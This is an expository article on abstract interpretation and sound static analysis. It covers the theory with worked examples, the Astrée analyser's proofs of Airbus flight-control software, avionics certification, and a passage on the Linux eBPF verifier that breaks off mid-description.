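# What abstract interpretation can and cannot prove about the safety of new algorithms

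## How a static analyser proves something about every run of a program

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for working out what a computer program can do without running it. A static analyser that applies the theory takes the program's text and computes a description that covers every possible run on every input, so nothing outside the description can happen. For example, if the description of a divisor's possible values excludes zero, no run ever divides by zero at that point.

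The French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the founding paper on abstract interpretation in 1977. Their early analyses computed bounds on the values of numerical variables. In *Abstract Interpretation* (2014), they listed uses including type inference, malware detection and systems biology, as well as production-quality verification tools in the transport, communication and medical industries. The method is interesting for safety because of its soundness. Miné's 2017 tutorial defines an analysis as sound if every property it derives is true of all actual executions.

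People use static analysers to check whether a program can crash, overrun its time limit, leak a secret key or overwrite its own code. Each question needs a specification, an exact statement of the claim to prove. The answer is a theorem about a mathematical model of the program. It applies to the real machine only if the analyser, its model of the programming language, the compiler and the hardware are correct, and the assumptions about the environment are true. All of these make up the trusted base of the proof.

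### States, runs and what no algorithm can compute

A program's state consists of the location that execution has reached in the code and the value of every variable. In the summer-school course *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, Urban (2025) writes the set of all states as Σ = L × (X → ℤ), where L is the set of code locations and X → ℤ is the set of all ways to give each variable an integer value. A transition relation τ contains the pair (s, s′) whenever a single step can lead from s to s′. A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows τ at each step. A step that reads input can have several possible successors, so reading an integer from 1 to 10 gives ten.

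The reachable states are those that occur in at least one run. Let I be the set of initial states, and let post(S) be the set of states one step away from some state in S. Then define

F(S) = I ∪ post(S).

The set of reachable states, R, is the least fixpoint of F, meaning the smallest set with F(R) = R. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, adds the initial states, then the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. If R contains no state in which the program is about to divide by zero, the program never divides by zero. An invariant is a statement that is true every time execution reaches a given point, such as "i is at most 102 whenever the loop begins another round". One can read invariants directly from R.

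No algorithm computes R for arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of the function a program computes. If a programming language can express every computable function, and some of its programs have such a property while others lack it, then no algorithm that always halts can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has the property. Dividing by zero on line 40 is a fact about how a program runs, not about the function it computes, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but it is undecidable too. If a program P contains no division, and a line that divides by zero is appended to it, the longer program divides by zero exactly when P halts. A perfect detector of division errors would therefore decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

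Rice's theorem rules out an automatic procedure that always finishes and correctly answers both yes and no for every program. It does not prove that software verification is hopeless, as people sometimes claim. It still allows proofs about particular programs, restricted languages in which every program halts, and procedures that sometimes answer "don't know". It also doesn't apply to properties of the program text, such as whether a certain instruction appears in it. Strictly, it doesn't apply to machines with finite memory either, but checking every possible state is still impractical, since ten 32-bit variables already have 2^320 combinations of values.

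Cousot and Cousot point out that any tool for an undecidable problem fails on infinitely many programs, and that its designer can choose only how it fails. The tool can give wrong answers, run forever or ask a human for help. Designers who use abstract interpretation usually avoid all three by accepting less precise results.

### Computing with descriptions

Urban illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, which comes to $75.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives $90. The rounded sum is easier to compute and can never be too low, so $90 is certainly enough to pay the bill. A shopper with $85 can also pay, but the $90 total does not prove it. Rounding up to the next five dollars instead gives $80, which proves that $85 is enough.

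An abstract domain is the family of descriptions an analyser can use in place of exact sets of states. The interval domain, one of the simplest, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Two functions connect descriptions with the sets they stand for. Concretisation, written γ, maps a description to the set of everything that fits it, so γ([a, b]) is the set of all integers from a to b. Abstraction, written α, maps a set to its tightest description, so α(S) = [min S, max S]. For example, abstraction maps {0, 3, 102} to [0, 102], and concretisation maps [0, 102] to all 103 integers from 0 to 102. A description that includes every state that can occur, and perhaps some that cannot, is an over-approximation.

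For intervals, the two functions form a Galois connection, meaning that α(S) is at least as precise as d exactly when S ⊆ γ(d). In some other domains, a set may have no tightest description. Cousot and Cousot give the example of enclosing a disc in a polygon. A polygon with more sides can always fit the disc more closely, so there is no best one, and the tool's designer has to choose an adequate polygon. The analysis is then less precise but still sound.

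Each kind of program step gets a transfer function, a rule for how the step changes a description. For the assignment i = i + 3 the rule takes [a, b] to [a + 3, b + 3]. Write f for the effect of a step on sets of states and f♯ for its transfer function. The step's rule is sound if, for every description d,

f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(f♯(d)).

If a state fits the old description, every result of applying the real step to it must fit the new one. Most of the work of building a sound analyser is making this true for every construct of a real programming language. Where two paths through the code meet, the analyser takes a join, a description that covers both. The join of [0, 0] and [3, 3] is [0, 3], which includes 1 and 2 although neither path produced them.

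Loops need one more idea. Combine the transfer functions and joins of the program into an abstract version of F, written F♯, and suppose the analyser finds a description d such that F♯(d) is already covered by d. Then soundness gives

F(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(F♯(d)) ⊆ γ(d).

So γ(d) contains all the initial states, and no step leads out of it. By induction on the number of steps, every reachable state lies in γ(d), however many times the loop runs. The proof depends only on d passing the check, so a guess that passes is as good as a d found by a long computation.

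Finding d by plain iteration can take very long or never end, so analysers use widening, a deliberate jump to a coarser description. The result of a widening must cover both of the descriptions it combines, and any sequence built by repeated widening must stop changing after finitely many steps. The standard widening for intervals keeps each bound that has not changed and replaces each bound that is still growing with infinity. This loses precision, but a later refining pass called narrowing often recovers some of it. Cousot and Cousot say that designing good operators of this kind is still an art, and they regard it as the most powerful and most difficult part of the theory.

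### A loop that counts in threes

Consider this program, in which i is an ordinary integer:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 3
x = 1 / (i - 101)
```

In reality, i takes the values 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 99, then becomes 102, and the loop ends. The divisor is then 1, so the program is safe.

An interval analysis starts at the loop head, the point just before the test, with [0, 0]. One pass through the loop produces [3, 3], and the join with the starting value is [0, 3]. Plain iteration would continue with [0, 6] and [0, 9] and stop growing at [0, 102], after 34 enlargements. If the limit were a billion instead of 100, it would need about 333 million. Widening avoids these steps. The lower bound has stayed at 0 and the upper bound has grown, so the analyser replaces [0, 3] with [0, +∞). It then checks this interval by applying the loop again. The test i < 100 reduces [0, +∞) to [0, 99],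 the addition gives [3, 102], and the join with [0, 0] gives [0, 102]. This lies inside [0, +∞), so the description is stable and covers every run.

The same computation also gives a tighter interval, [0, 102]. The analyser may keep it, because applying F♯ once to a sound description yields another sound description. This is the refining pass. At the exit the test has failed, so i is at least 100 and the interval shrinks to [100, 102]. The divisor i − 101 then lies in [−1, 1]. Because that interval contains zero, the analyser raises a false alarm, which warns of an error that no run can produce.

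Further passes would not help, because [0, 102] is already the smallest interval that contains every value i takes at the loop head. The imprecision comes from the interval domain, since an interval that contains 99 and 102 also contains 100 and 101. Both of those fail the loop test, so the analysis includes them among the possible exit values. The domain can represent the true exit value as [102, 102], but the analysis computes the exit interval from the one at the loop head.

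The remedy is a second domain, with descriptions of the form "i is a multiple of 3". Zero is a multiple of 3 and adding 3 preserves the property, so it holds at the loop head and at the exit. The only multiple of 3 in [100, 102] is 102, so the analyser tightens the interval to that value, finds that the divisor is exactly 1, and no longer raises the alarm.

| Point in the program | Intervals alone | Intervals and "multiple of 3" | Real values |
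|---|---|---|---|
| Loop head, after widening | [0, +∞) | multiples of 3 from 0 up | 0, 3, …, 102 |
| Loop head, after the refining pass | [0, 102] | multiples of 3 in [0, 102] | 0, 3, …, 102 |
| After the loop | [100, 102] | 102 | 102 |
| Divisor i − 101 | [−1, 1] | 1 | 1 |

Specialists call such a combination, in which each domain makes the other more precise, a reduced product. Industrial tools depend on it. Cousot (2015) lists intervals and simple congruences, the family that includes "multiple of 3", among the domains in the analyser Astrée. Both domains describe one variable at a time, so they cannot record how variables relate to each other. If x lies in [0, 1] and the program sets y = x and then z = x − y, intervals put z in [−1, 1], although z is always 0. Proving that z is 0 requires a relational domain, which can record that x and y are equal but needs more time and memory.

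If the divisor is changed to i − 102, the program does divide by zero. Interval analysis alone raises an alarm on both versions, and you can't tell from the alarm which one is safe. Someone has to either investigate each alarm or reject every program that raises one, as the Linux kernel does with the untrusted programs it checks before loading.

### Neighbouring methods

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs, so it can reveal real faults but cannot rule out faults on inputs nobody tried. The counting loop takes no input, so a single test run would have been enough to check it. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is too many to test them all.

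Bug-finding tools also read code without running it, but their makers aim for useful warnings rather than a guarantee of catching every fault. Cousot and Cousot mention commercial products that follow a loop for only two iterations and use no widening. On the counting loop, such a product would cover the values 0, 3 and 6, none of which reaches the exit, so it could miss a fault after the loop. The product may well be worth its price, but a lack of warnings doesn't prove that the program has no faults, and Cousot and Cousot complain that vendors do not always make this clear.

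Model checking explores every state of a model of the system. Urban describes it as sound and complete with respect to the model, meaning that it misses no errors in the model and raises no false alarms about it. However, the model may not match the software. Analysers built on abstract interpretation work directly on source or object code, and are in general incomplete.

In interactive or deductive proof, a person supplies the key steps, especially the loop invariants, and software checks the logic. This is the most expressive of the methods and can prove that a sorting routine sorts or that a compiler preserves meaning, but it is limited by the human effort it requires. An abstract interpreter has to find the invariants by itself. Cousot and Cousot consider this the harder problem, but they add that user-guided verification soon becomes impractical when the information the user must supply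 grows exponentially with the size of the program.

People who analyse running programs usually call an analysis "sound" if it warns only of true bugs, whereas in static analysis the word means that the analysis catches all of them (Smaragdakis, 2016). The static sense is the one that matters for proving that bugs are absent.

### Crashes, endless loops and comparisons between runs

Knowing the reachable states is enough to prove a large class of claims called safety properties. A safety property has the form "this bad thing never happens", and a single finite run is enough to refute it, as Urban notes. Examples include the absence of division by zero, access outside an array and overflow of a machine integer. An analyser can prove a safety property by showing that an over-approximation of the program's runs stays inside the permitted set, because the over-approximation includes every actual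 run.

Termination is different because no finite run can refute the claim that a program eventually stops; the program might stop one step later. Urban's course uses the example of a program that divides a by b, where both can be any non-negative integers. It sets r to a, then repeatedly subtracts b from r while r is at least b. If b is 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever, without a crash or a forbidden value in any variable. An over-approximation of reachable states limits which states the program can enter, but it cannot guarantee that execution ever reaches the end of the program. A termination proof needs a different kind of argument, typically based on a quantity that decreases with every iteration and cannot decrease forever.

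Other claims compare two runs of a program. One example is "Changing the secret key never changes what an outsider can observe", which security researchers call noninterference. One run alone can neither satisfy nor violate it, because a counterexample is a pair of runs. Cousot and Cousot accommodate such claims by treating a program property as a set of sets of runs, whereas a safety property needs only a set of permitted runs. An analysis that computes only a set of reachable states discards the information about which run each state came from, and no later step can recover it.

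### Unsound on purpose

Most makers of static analysers do not insist on soundness. Livshits and colleagues explained why in a 2015 manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*. Every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of was deliberately unsound in some way, and they found that virtually all published whole-program analyses were unsound too.

A few language features cause this. JavaScript's eval runs a string of text as code. Java's reflection lets a program pick classes and methods by name while it runs. In C, setjmp and longjmp let execution jump from one part of a program to another. An analyser can treat such a feature soundly by assuming that it could do anything. But then, after an eval, every variable may hold any value, and the analyser's descriptions become useless. The loss of precision also makes the descriptions enormous, which makes the analysis very slow. Implementers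 therefore pretend that eval does nothing, unless the analyser can work out the string in advance.

The manifesto proposes the word "soundy" for an analysis that over-approximates most of the language and under-approximates a short, well-known list of features. It defends the practice because code completion, navigation and general bug detection remain useful to many users even when the analysis misses some behaviour. It criticises papers that mention their exclusions only in passing or not at all, which leads casual readers to believe that the analysis is sound. These exclusions are rarely minor. Few JavaScript programs beyond a certain size avoid eval, and an analysis of the Eclipse development environment that ignores reflection will probably skip most of the program.

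The manifesto's description of general-purpose tools is hard to dispute, but its defence of them does not extend to uses where safety is at stake, and the manifesto itself distinguishes bug detectors from program verifiers. If someone relies on a tool to show that a program cannot leak data or alter its own code, the main danger is code created during the run, and an analyser that ignores the effects of eval has excluded that danger by assumption. "Sound except for eval" is a respectable result for a program without eval, but it gives no guarantee for one that uses it. Any claim of proof therefore has to come with a list of the features it leaves out and evidence that the program avoids them.

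### Where practitioners say the method stands

In October 2025, 36 researchers from universities and companies spent a week on these questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the organisers' account by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, calls sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but concedes that it is little used in desktop and web software. Many companies still rely on shallow checks of the program text. The organisers see new opportunities in web security and connected devices, but report no significant resurgence in industrial use. That admission deserves some weight because they have spent their careers on the method.

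Participants could each cast as many votes as they liked on the open problems. Explaining results to users got the most votes (20), ahead of standardised analysis across several programming languages (18), combining large language models with static analysis (15), and using analysis earlier in development (13). Richer mathematical domains for non-linear arithmetic, which one of the groups wanted for avionics and machine learning, got 7. The votes reflect only these participants' priorities, but the top-ranked problems are more about getting people to use and understand the tools than about the underlying mathematics.

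The working group on explanation discussed a case much like the counting loop, in which an analyser warns that a + b may overflow. The overly large intervals for a and b come partly from the function's parameters and partly from an earlier widening. If the tool reports the parameters as a source, the programmer can add assertions about them and run the analysis again. If it reports the widening, it is far less clear what the programmer could do. The group wondered, half-seriously, about an annotation that tells the tool to try harder.

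Another group considered letting developers propose invariants. Ferrara and colleagues note that an analyser can use such a proposal without assuming it is correct, by treating it as a threshold at which widening pauses. In the counting loop, a suggested bound of 102 makes the analyser jump from [0, 3] to [0, 102] instead of to infinity, and the stability check confirms the result. If the suggestion is wrongly 50, the analyser tries [0, 50], the next trip around the loop produces 53, the check fails, and widening continues. A wrong suggestion therefore slows the analysis but doesn't make the proof unsound. The seminar's discussion of language models describes a similar approach to computationally demanding problems such as floating-point analysis, in which the model offers hints that narrow the search and a conventional tool validates the outcome. The group also suggested that models could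 pick out probable false alarms, but this use lacks the same safeguard, so the guarantee is lost if a model dismisses a true alarm and nobody checks.

Patrick Cousot opened the seminar with a talk on problems "never or hardly solved", some of which he dates back more than fifty years. His list starts with defining what programming languages mean, followed by efficiency, soundness, scalability and finding the inductive arguments that proofs about loops depend on. It also includes widening, whose design he and Radhia Cousot had called an art eleven years earlier, as well as complex data structures, the lack of precise specifications for libraries, programmers' lack of skill with analysers, and the belief that artificial intelligence will solve everything. The talk's abstract doesn't rank the problems or argue for them, and some entries are complaints about colleagues and reviewers. But a separate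 working group reported similar problems with language semantics and libraries from its own experience. It found that writing a sound semantics for a full programming language is slow and difficult, that researchers tend to explain their methods on tiny languages instead, and that modern software relies on large libraries whose behaviour nobody has specified. A transfer function can be sound only relative to some statement of what the program step does, and no such statement exists for much of the code in daily use.

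## Airbus flight-control software and the Astrée analyser

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers use input from sensors and the pilot's controls to work out how to move the control surfaces. Airbus builds its airliners this way, and verifying their flight-control code is the best-known success of abstract interpretation. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which included Patrick and Radhia Cousot, began writing the analyser Astrée in November 2001. Two years later, it proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, a program of 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors. According to the project's web page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC and used 300 MB of memory.

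The proof covers every operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. It also covers arithmetic overflow, breaches of the user's coding rules, and failures of any assertions that programmers have added. A coding rule may be stricter than the hardware, for instance by forbidding a 16-bit number to wrap round from 32,767 to −32,768 on a processor where that is well defined. Users don't have to write any specification beyond these rules and assertions, because the C standard serves as one.

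An arithmetic overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, and the accident renewed interest in formal verification (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019). Other run-time errors can take longer to notice. Souyris and Delmas point out in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that a program can keep running after an out-of-bounds array access and do serious harm before the fault is detected.

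### From 1,200 alarms to none

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team dealt with the main obstacle, false alarms. They estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, dismissing them by hand would take several person-years. So they began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, assumed that every alarm about it was false, and traced the alarms to their causes.

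Sometimes a transfer function discarded more information than necessary, or a widening extrapolated too far. In other cases the proof needed a fact that no existing domain could express, so someone had to design a new one. One repair often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because imprecision in a single value carries over to everything computed from it. On the team's main program, with 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions.

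When a program counts outside events, an interval analysis cannot rule out that the counter will overflow. But the counter grows by at most one per tick of the program's clock, and the aircraft never runs for more than a fixed number of ticks. The team added a hidden clock variable and a domain that bounds each variable's sum with the clock and its difference from the clock. These bounds are enough to prove that the counters stay in range.

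Another addition was the octagon domain, which records constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so applying it to 10,000 variables at once is impractical. Astrée instead forms small packs of variables that the program uses together. It made 2,600 packs for the main program, averaging four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result. Keeping just those 400 for later runs cut the analysis time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and memory use from 550 MB to 150 MB.

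The invariant that Astrée found for the program's main loop fills 4.5 MB of text. It includes 16,500 intervals, 25,400 statements about the clock and 38,300 octagon constraints. It also contains more than 16,000 floating-point constants, at most 550 of which occur in the program. Deductive proof would have required a person to supply all this by hand, which would hardly have been possible.

Later analyses covered larger programs. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports no false alarms on three programs of up to 400,000 lines. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's primary flight-control code at a million lines, and the IEEE Control Systems Society reports that an analysis of the aircraft's fly-by-wire code took 14 hours and also produced no false alarms. Most of these figures come from people who built the tool. Delmas and Souyris, who worked at Airbus and had to deal with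 the alarms themselves, give the customer's view in *Astrée*.

| Program | Lines of C | Time | Memory | False alarms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main program, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 550 MB | 11, or 3 in some versions | Blanchet and colleagues |
| A340, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 300 MB | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| Control software, 2005 | 70,000 | 46 min | 599 MB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
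| Control software, 2005 | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 1.3 GB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
| Control software, 2005 | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 2.2 GB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
| Airbus control program | 200,000 | about 6 h | not given | 0 after tuning | Delmas and Souyris |

The first run on the 200,000-line Airbus program produced 467 alarms. Many came from a small routine that fades from one signal to another over a set number of steps. Astrée's estimate of the routine's output was about 200 times wider than its input range, and a second use of the routine pushed the estimate to the largest number the machine can represent. No user setting helped. The Astrée team found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

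The next source of alarms was an interpolation function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring table entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, but Astrée was analysing all the table positions together and could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers inserted a directive to analyse each position separately, and the number of alarms dropped to 11.

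Some of those last alarms were real. One was for a division by the sum of two hardware registers. The program had just checked that each was at least 25, but it read them again for the division, and a register can change between readings, so the check did not rule out division by zero. Another was for a constant too large for the signed 32-bit integer it was stored in, which makes the result depend on the compiler. Souyris and Delmas report that an engineer with no special expertise in the tool reduced the false alarms to zero.

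When Astrée warns that a program may write outside an array, it continues the analysis as if the write had stayed inside, because after a bad write the program could do anything. A real error can therefore hide later ones, so even one unresolved alarm leaves the proof incomplete.

### What made this code tractable

Control engineers specify these programs as block diagrams, and a generator turns the diagrams into C. Every program in the family reads its inputs, computes new values, writes its outputs, waits for the next clock tick and starts again. Tasks run in an order fixed in advance, and the inner loops are short.

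The code has no recursion, so Astrée can analyse a function afresh at each call, as if its body were written there. The code also allocates no memory while running, so the set of variables is fixed from the start. One generator writes most of the code, so the same few idioms recur throughout a program and in its successors, and a domain designed for one idiom is useful in many places. But the generated code is also harder to analyse in one respect, because it often stores the result of a test in a Boolean variable and uses it much later, whereas a person would act on the result immediately. Astrée needed another domain to track what each stored result implies about the numerical variables.

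The proof depends partly on what the engineers specified. They supplied a range for every input, rewrote some assembly functions in C and removed others, and declared that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1. They also limited the main loop to 3,600,000 ticks, or ten hours at 100 ticks per second. All of this is part of the trusted base. If a sensor delivers a value outside its declared range, the proof no longer applies to that flight.

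The analysis needs the time limit to bound rounding errors as well as counters. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, consider a variable that the program divides by a constant and then multiplies by the same constant on every tick. In exact arithmetic the variable never changes, but rounding can make it drift. With 32-bit numbers, their formula limits its growth over ten hours to a factor of about 1.43, which is harmless, but gives no finite bound for a program that runs forever.

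Astrée has since been extended to programs well outside this family. AbsInt, which sells it, reports a 2008 proof for a C version of the docking software of the Jules Verne, a European cargo spacecraft. Spacecraft software represents rotations with quaternions, groups of four numbers whose length should stay at 1, and the team wrote a domain to track that length. Cousot and colleagues expected that programs whose tasks interrupt one another would require a complete redesign of the memory domain and the iteration method. A successor project, AstréeA, tackled these programs. The current product also accepts C++, and the reseller INDES claims on its page *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer* that it supports recursion and dynamic memory allocation.

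It is easier for an analyser to accept a program than to prove it correct without false alarms. In *INS*, a page about AstréeA from the French national research agency (ANR), the researchers say that an analyser can achieve zero false alarms if it is specialised for a class of properties and programs. Delmas and Souyris ran into that limit when they analysed an avionics program that reformats messages. One false alarm remained despite everything they tried, until the Astrée team improved how the interval and octagon domains exchange information.

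### A filter that intervals cannot bound

Flight-control programs smooth their sensor readings with digital filters, which were unfamiliar to the first versions of Astrée. A second-order filter computes each output from the two previous outputs and a new input. Take this one, starting from zero:

s(n) = 1.5·s(n−1) − 0.7·s(n−2) + t, with |t| ≤ 1.

After a single disturbance, the output oscillates and gradually settles. Even the worst possible sequence of inputs cannot push it beyond about 9.3. To rule out overflow, an analyser only has to prove some reasonable bound.

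The interval domain cannot find a finite bound. If the last two outputs lie in [−M, M], intervals show only that the next output is at most 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 = 2.2M + 1 in size, which is always more than M. Starting at 1, the bound grows to 3.2, then 8.04, then 18.7, and widening sends it to infinity. Successive outputs tend to be close together, so the term −0.7·s(n−2) cancels much of 1.5·s(n−1), but the interval domain bounds each output separately and cannot record this relationship.

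Cousot and colleagues observe that the interval domain can't use even correct output bounds supplied by the user, because the bounds are not stable. If M is 9.3, one more step gives 21.5. Having developers propose bounds as widening thresholds, as suggested at the Dagstuhl seminar, would therefore fail here unless the analyser also had a better domain.

The filter's state is a point in the plane whose coordinates are the latest output, X, and the one before it, Y. Each step rotates the set of possible points and shrinks it slightly. Octagons fail because, like boxes, they always have some corner that sticks out of the old outline after the rotation. A suitable ellipse has no corners and stays inside its old outline.

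### The ellipse

The right ellipse comes from the expression

Q(X, Y) = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y².

Leave out the input for a moment. One step replaces X by X′ = 1.5X − 0.7Y and replaces Y by X. Since X′ − 1.5X = −0.7Y,

Q(X′, X) = X′(X′ − 1.5X) + 0.7X² = −0.7Y(1.5X − 0.7Y) + 0.7X² = 0.7·Q(X, Y).

So every step multiplies Q by exactly 0.7. The square root of Q behaves like a distance from the origin. Each step shrinks this distance by a factor of √0.7, about 0.837, and the new input then adds at most 1. If the distance was at most r before the step, it is at most 0.837r + 1 afterwards. This is no larger than r as long as r is at least 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.12. Squaring gives k ≈ 37.5, and the region

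X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ 37.5

is an invariant. The filter starts inside the ellipse and no step leads out of it. The largest value of |X| on the ellipse is 2√0.7 · √(37.5/0.55) ≈ 13.8, so the output can never exceed 13.8. That is about half as much again as the true maximum of 9.3, but it makes no difference when the danger is an overflow at 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Blanchet and colleagues state the result for any filter X′ = aX − bY + t with 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and |t| ≤ t_M. The ellipse X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k is preserved whenever k ≥ (t_M/(1 − √b))². This holds for real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds after each operation. If f is the largest relative rounding error, a point inside the ellipse of size k moves to a point inside the ellipse of size

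δ(k) = ((√b + 4f·(|a|√b + b)/√(4b − a²))·√k + (1 + f)·t_M)².

The analyser must find a k for which δ(k) ≤ k. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, f is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which raises the shrinking factor of 0.837 by less than a millionth. Leaving out this correction for rounding would hardly change the answer, but the theorem would then apply to a program that uses exact arithmetic rather than the floating-point program that runs on the aircraft.

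Real filters usually combine several recent inputs as well. The project's web page has an example with the same coefficients, 1.5 and 0.7, whose input term is 0.5 times the current input, minus 0.7 times the previous one, plus 0.4 times the one before that. The inputs never exceed 350, so treating the input term as an arbitrary disturbance of up to 1.6 × 350 = 560 would give an output bound of about 7,700, whereas Astrée computes a bound of 1,327.05. As Bertrane and colleagues explain, contributions from successive inputs partly cancel, so the analyser tracks those of the last few inputs exactly and uses the ellipse only to bound the rest.

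Control engineers have long used quadratic expressions like Q, called Lyapunov functions, to prove stability. Astrée could not use such a function until people had built it in. Blanchet and colleagues looked for places where the existing domains gave no information about some variables, and recognised the filter pattern there. They worked out the invariant by hand on typical examples, then wrote a domain that reads a and b from the program and computes k. Jérôme Feret, a member of the team, published a fuller theory of filter domains in 2004. Souyris and Delmas report that the filter domain removed every false alarm caused by overestimating filter outputs.

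Cousot and colleagues thought the automatic refinement methods of the time could not have discovered the ellipse. Such a method learns from examples in which a candidate invariant fails. Here the examples would be a finite list of points escaping from boxes, and the method would have to derive the ellipse from them, along with the data structures and algorithms for computing with ellipses. Bertrane and colleagues call filters a case of "impossible automatic refinement". They concede that many straight lines can enclose an ellipse, but say that choosing the lines is almost as hard as finding the ellipse. Neither paper proves that no algorithm could do it, so "impossible" is too strong as a theorem, though it accurately describes how this proof came about.

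### No useful domain is exact for every program

No number of additions of this kind will finish an analyser. Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Logozzo and Francesco Ranzato proved in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015) that only trivial domains are complete for all programs. An analysis is complete for a program if it loses nothing beyond what the domain itself cannot express. Its result is then the same as if someone had computed the exact set of outcomes first and abstracted it only at the end. One of the trivial domains keeps every set of states exactly, so no analyser can compute with it in general. The other has a single description, "anything can happen", so it has no precision to lose.

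Intervals failed this test on the loop that counts in threes, where the analysis returned [100, 102] although an interval can express the true exit value, 102. Anyone can write a program that causes a similar failure for any domain that is neither exact nor completely uninformative. They need to find a set whose description includes an extra value, then make the program do something harmful only on that value. Adding multiples of 3 to the domain fixed the counting loop, but the combination is itself a domain, and its analysis fails on other programs.

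None of this contradicts the results at Airbus. Blanchet and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any finite class of programs some abstract domain gives full precision, but someone still has to find that domain and make it fast enough. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise to be practical, and they conclude that its supplier must be ready to add or improve domains. On an unfamiliar algorithm, a sound analyser raises alarms rather than proving something false, and the proof has to wait until someone works out the necessary mathematics.

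### What aircraft certification accepts

When Airbus ran these analyses, the standard for airborne software was DO-178B. In December 2011 its American publisher, RTCA, replaced it with DO-178C and issued a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. DO-178C sets objectives, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the software meets them. The number of objectives depends on how severe a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71.

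One objective is that the source code be accurate and consistent. This covers arithmetic overflow, floating-point arithmetic and uninitialised variables, which an analyser like Astrée can check, and stack use and worst-case execution time, which need other tools. DO-333 lets a manufacturer use formal analysis as evidence for such objectives in place of reviews and, under some conditions, in place of tests. It names abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof as acceptable methods.

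The manufacturer has to show that the method is sound, and to state and defend every assumption behind the analysis. For the Airbus program, those would include the input ranges and the ten-hour limit. If nobody checks the tool's output by other means, the tool must go through a qualification process. A "soundy" analyser would meet the soundness requirement only if the manufacturer could show that the program avoids the features the analyser ignores.

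Astrée analyses C source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code compiled from it. To use a proof about the source in place of tests on the executable, the manufacturer must also show that compilation preserves the proved property. DO-333 still requires some testing on the target computer in every case, because an analysis based on a model of the hardware cannot detect differences between the model and the real hardware.

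The manufacturer must also show that the software meets its requirements, because code that moves a control surface the wrong way can still be free of run-time errors. Souyris and Delmas say that their proof does not show that the program is safe, and they describe separate work at Airbus on execution time, memory use and the precision of floating-point results.

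## The Linux kernel's check on untrusted programs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, devices and all other programs, so one bad write inside it can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. Linux nevertheless lets users load small programs into its kernel while it is running. Companies use this mechanism, called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), to filter network traffic, balance load, monitor performance and enforce security rules. Before an eBPF program runs, the eBPF verifier, a static analyser inside the kernel, accepts or rejects it. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) calls the verifier arguably the most widely used abstract interpreter, because it runs on billions of devices.

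At Airbus, engineers investigated alarms one by one, and the Astrée team could write a new domain when they got stuck. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, must analyse unfamiliar code in the time it takes to load a program, and nobody investigates its alarms because it rejects any program that triggers one. False alarms therefore burden the people who write the programs, while a missed error can expose the whole machine.

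To pass the check, a program must use only memory it has permission to use, treat data as the right type, release every lock it takes, stay within the kernel's small stack, and finish running. The kernel then compiles the program to machine code and attaches it to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet.

### Five descriptions of each register

An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers. Many memory accesses depend on a number in a register, so the verifier has to work out which numbers each register can hold. It keeps five descriptions per register. Four are intervals, two for the full 64 bits and two for the lower 32 bits. In each pair, one interval treats the bits as an unsigned number and the other treats them as a signed number. The same bits can stand for different numbers in the two readings. For example, 64 ones in a row mean 2^64 − 1 if unsigned and −1 if signed.

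The fifth description is a tristate number, or tnum, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. The kernel stores a tnum as two 64-bit words, v and m. A 1 in m means that the bit in that position is unknown, and a 0 means that v gives its value. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, in *Verifying the Verifier*, define the set of numbers it stands for as

γ(v, m) = {x : x & ~m = v},

where & is bitwise "and", and ~ flips every bit.

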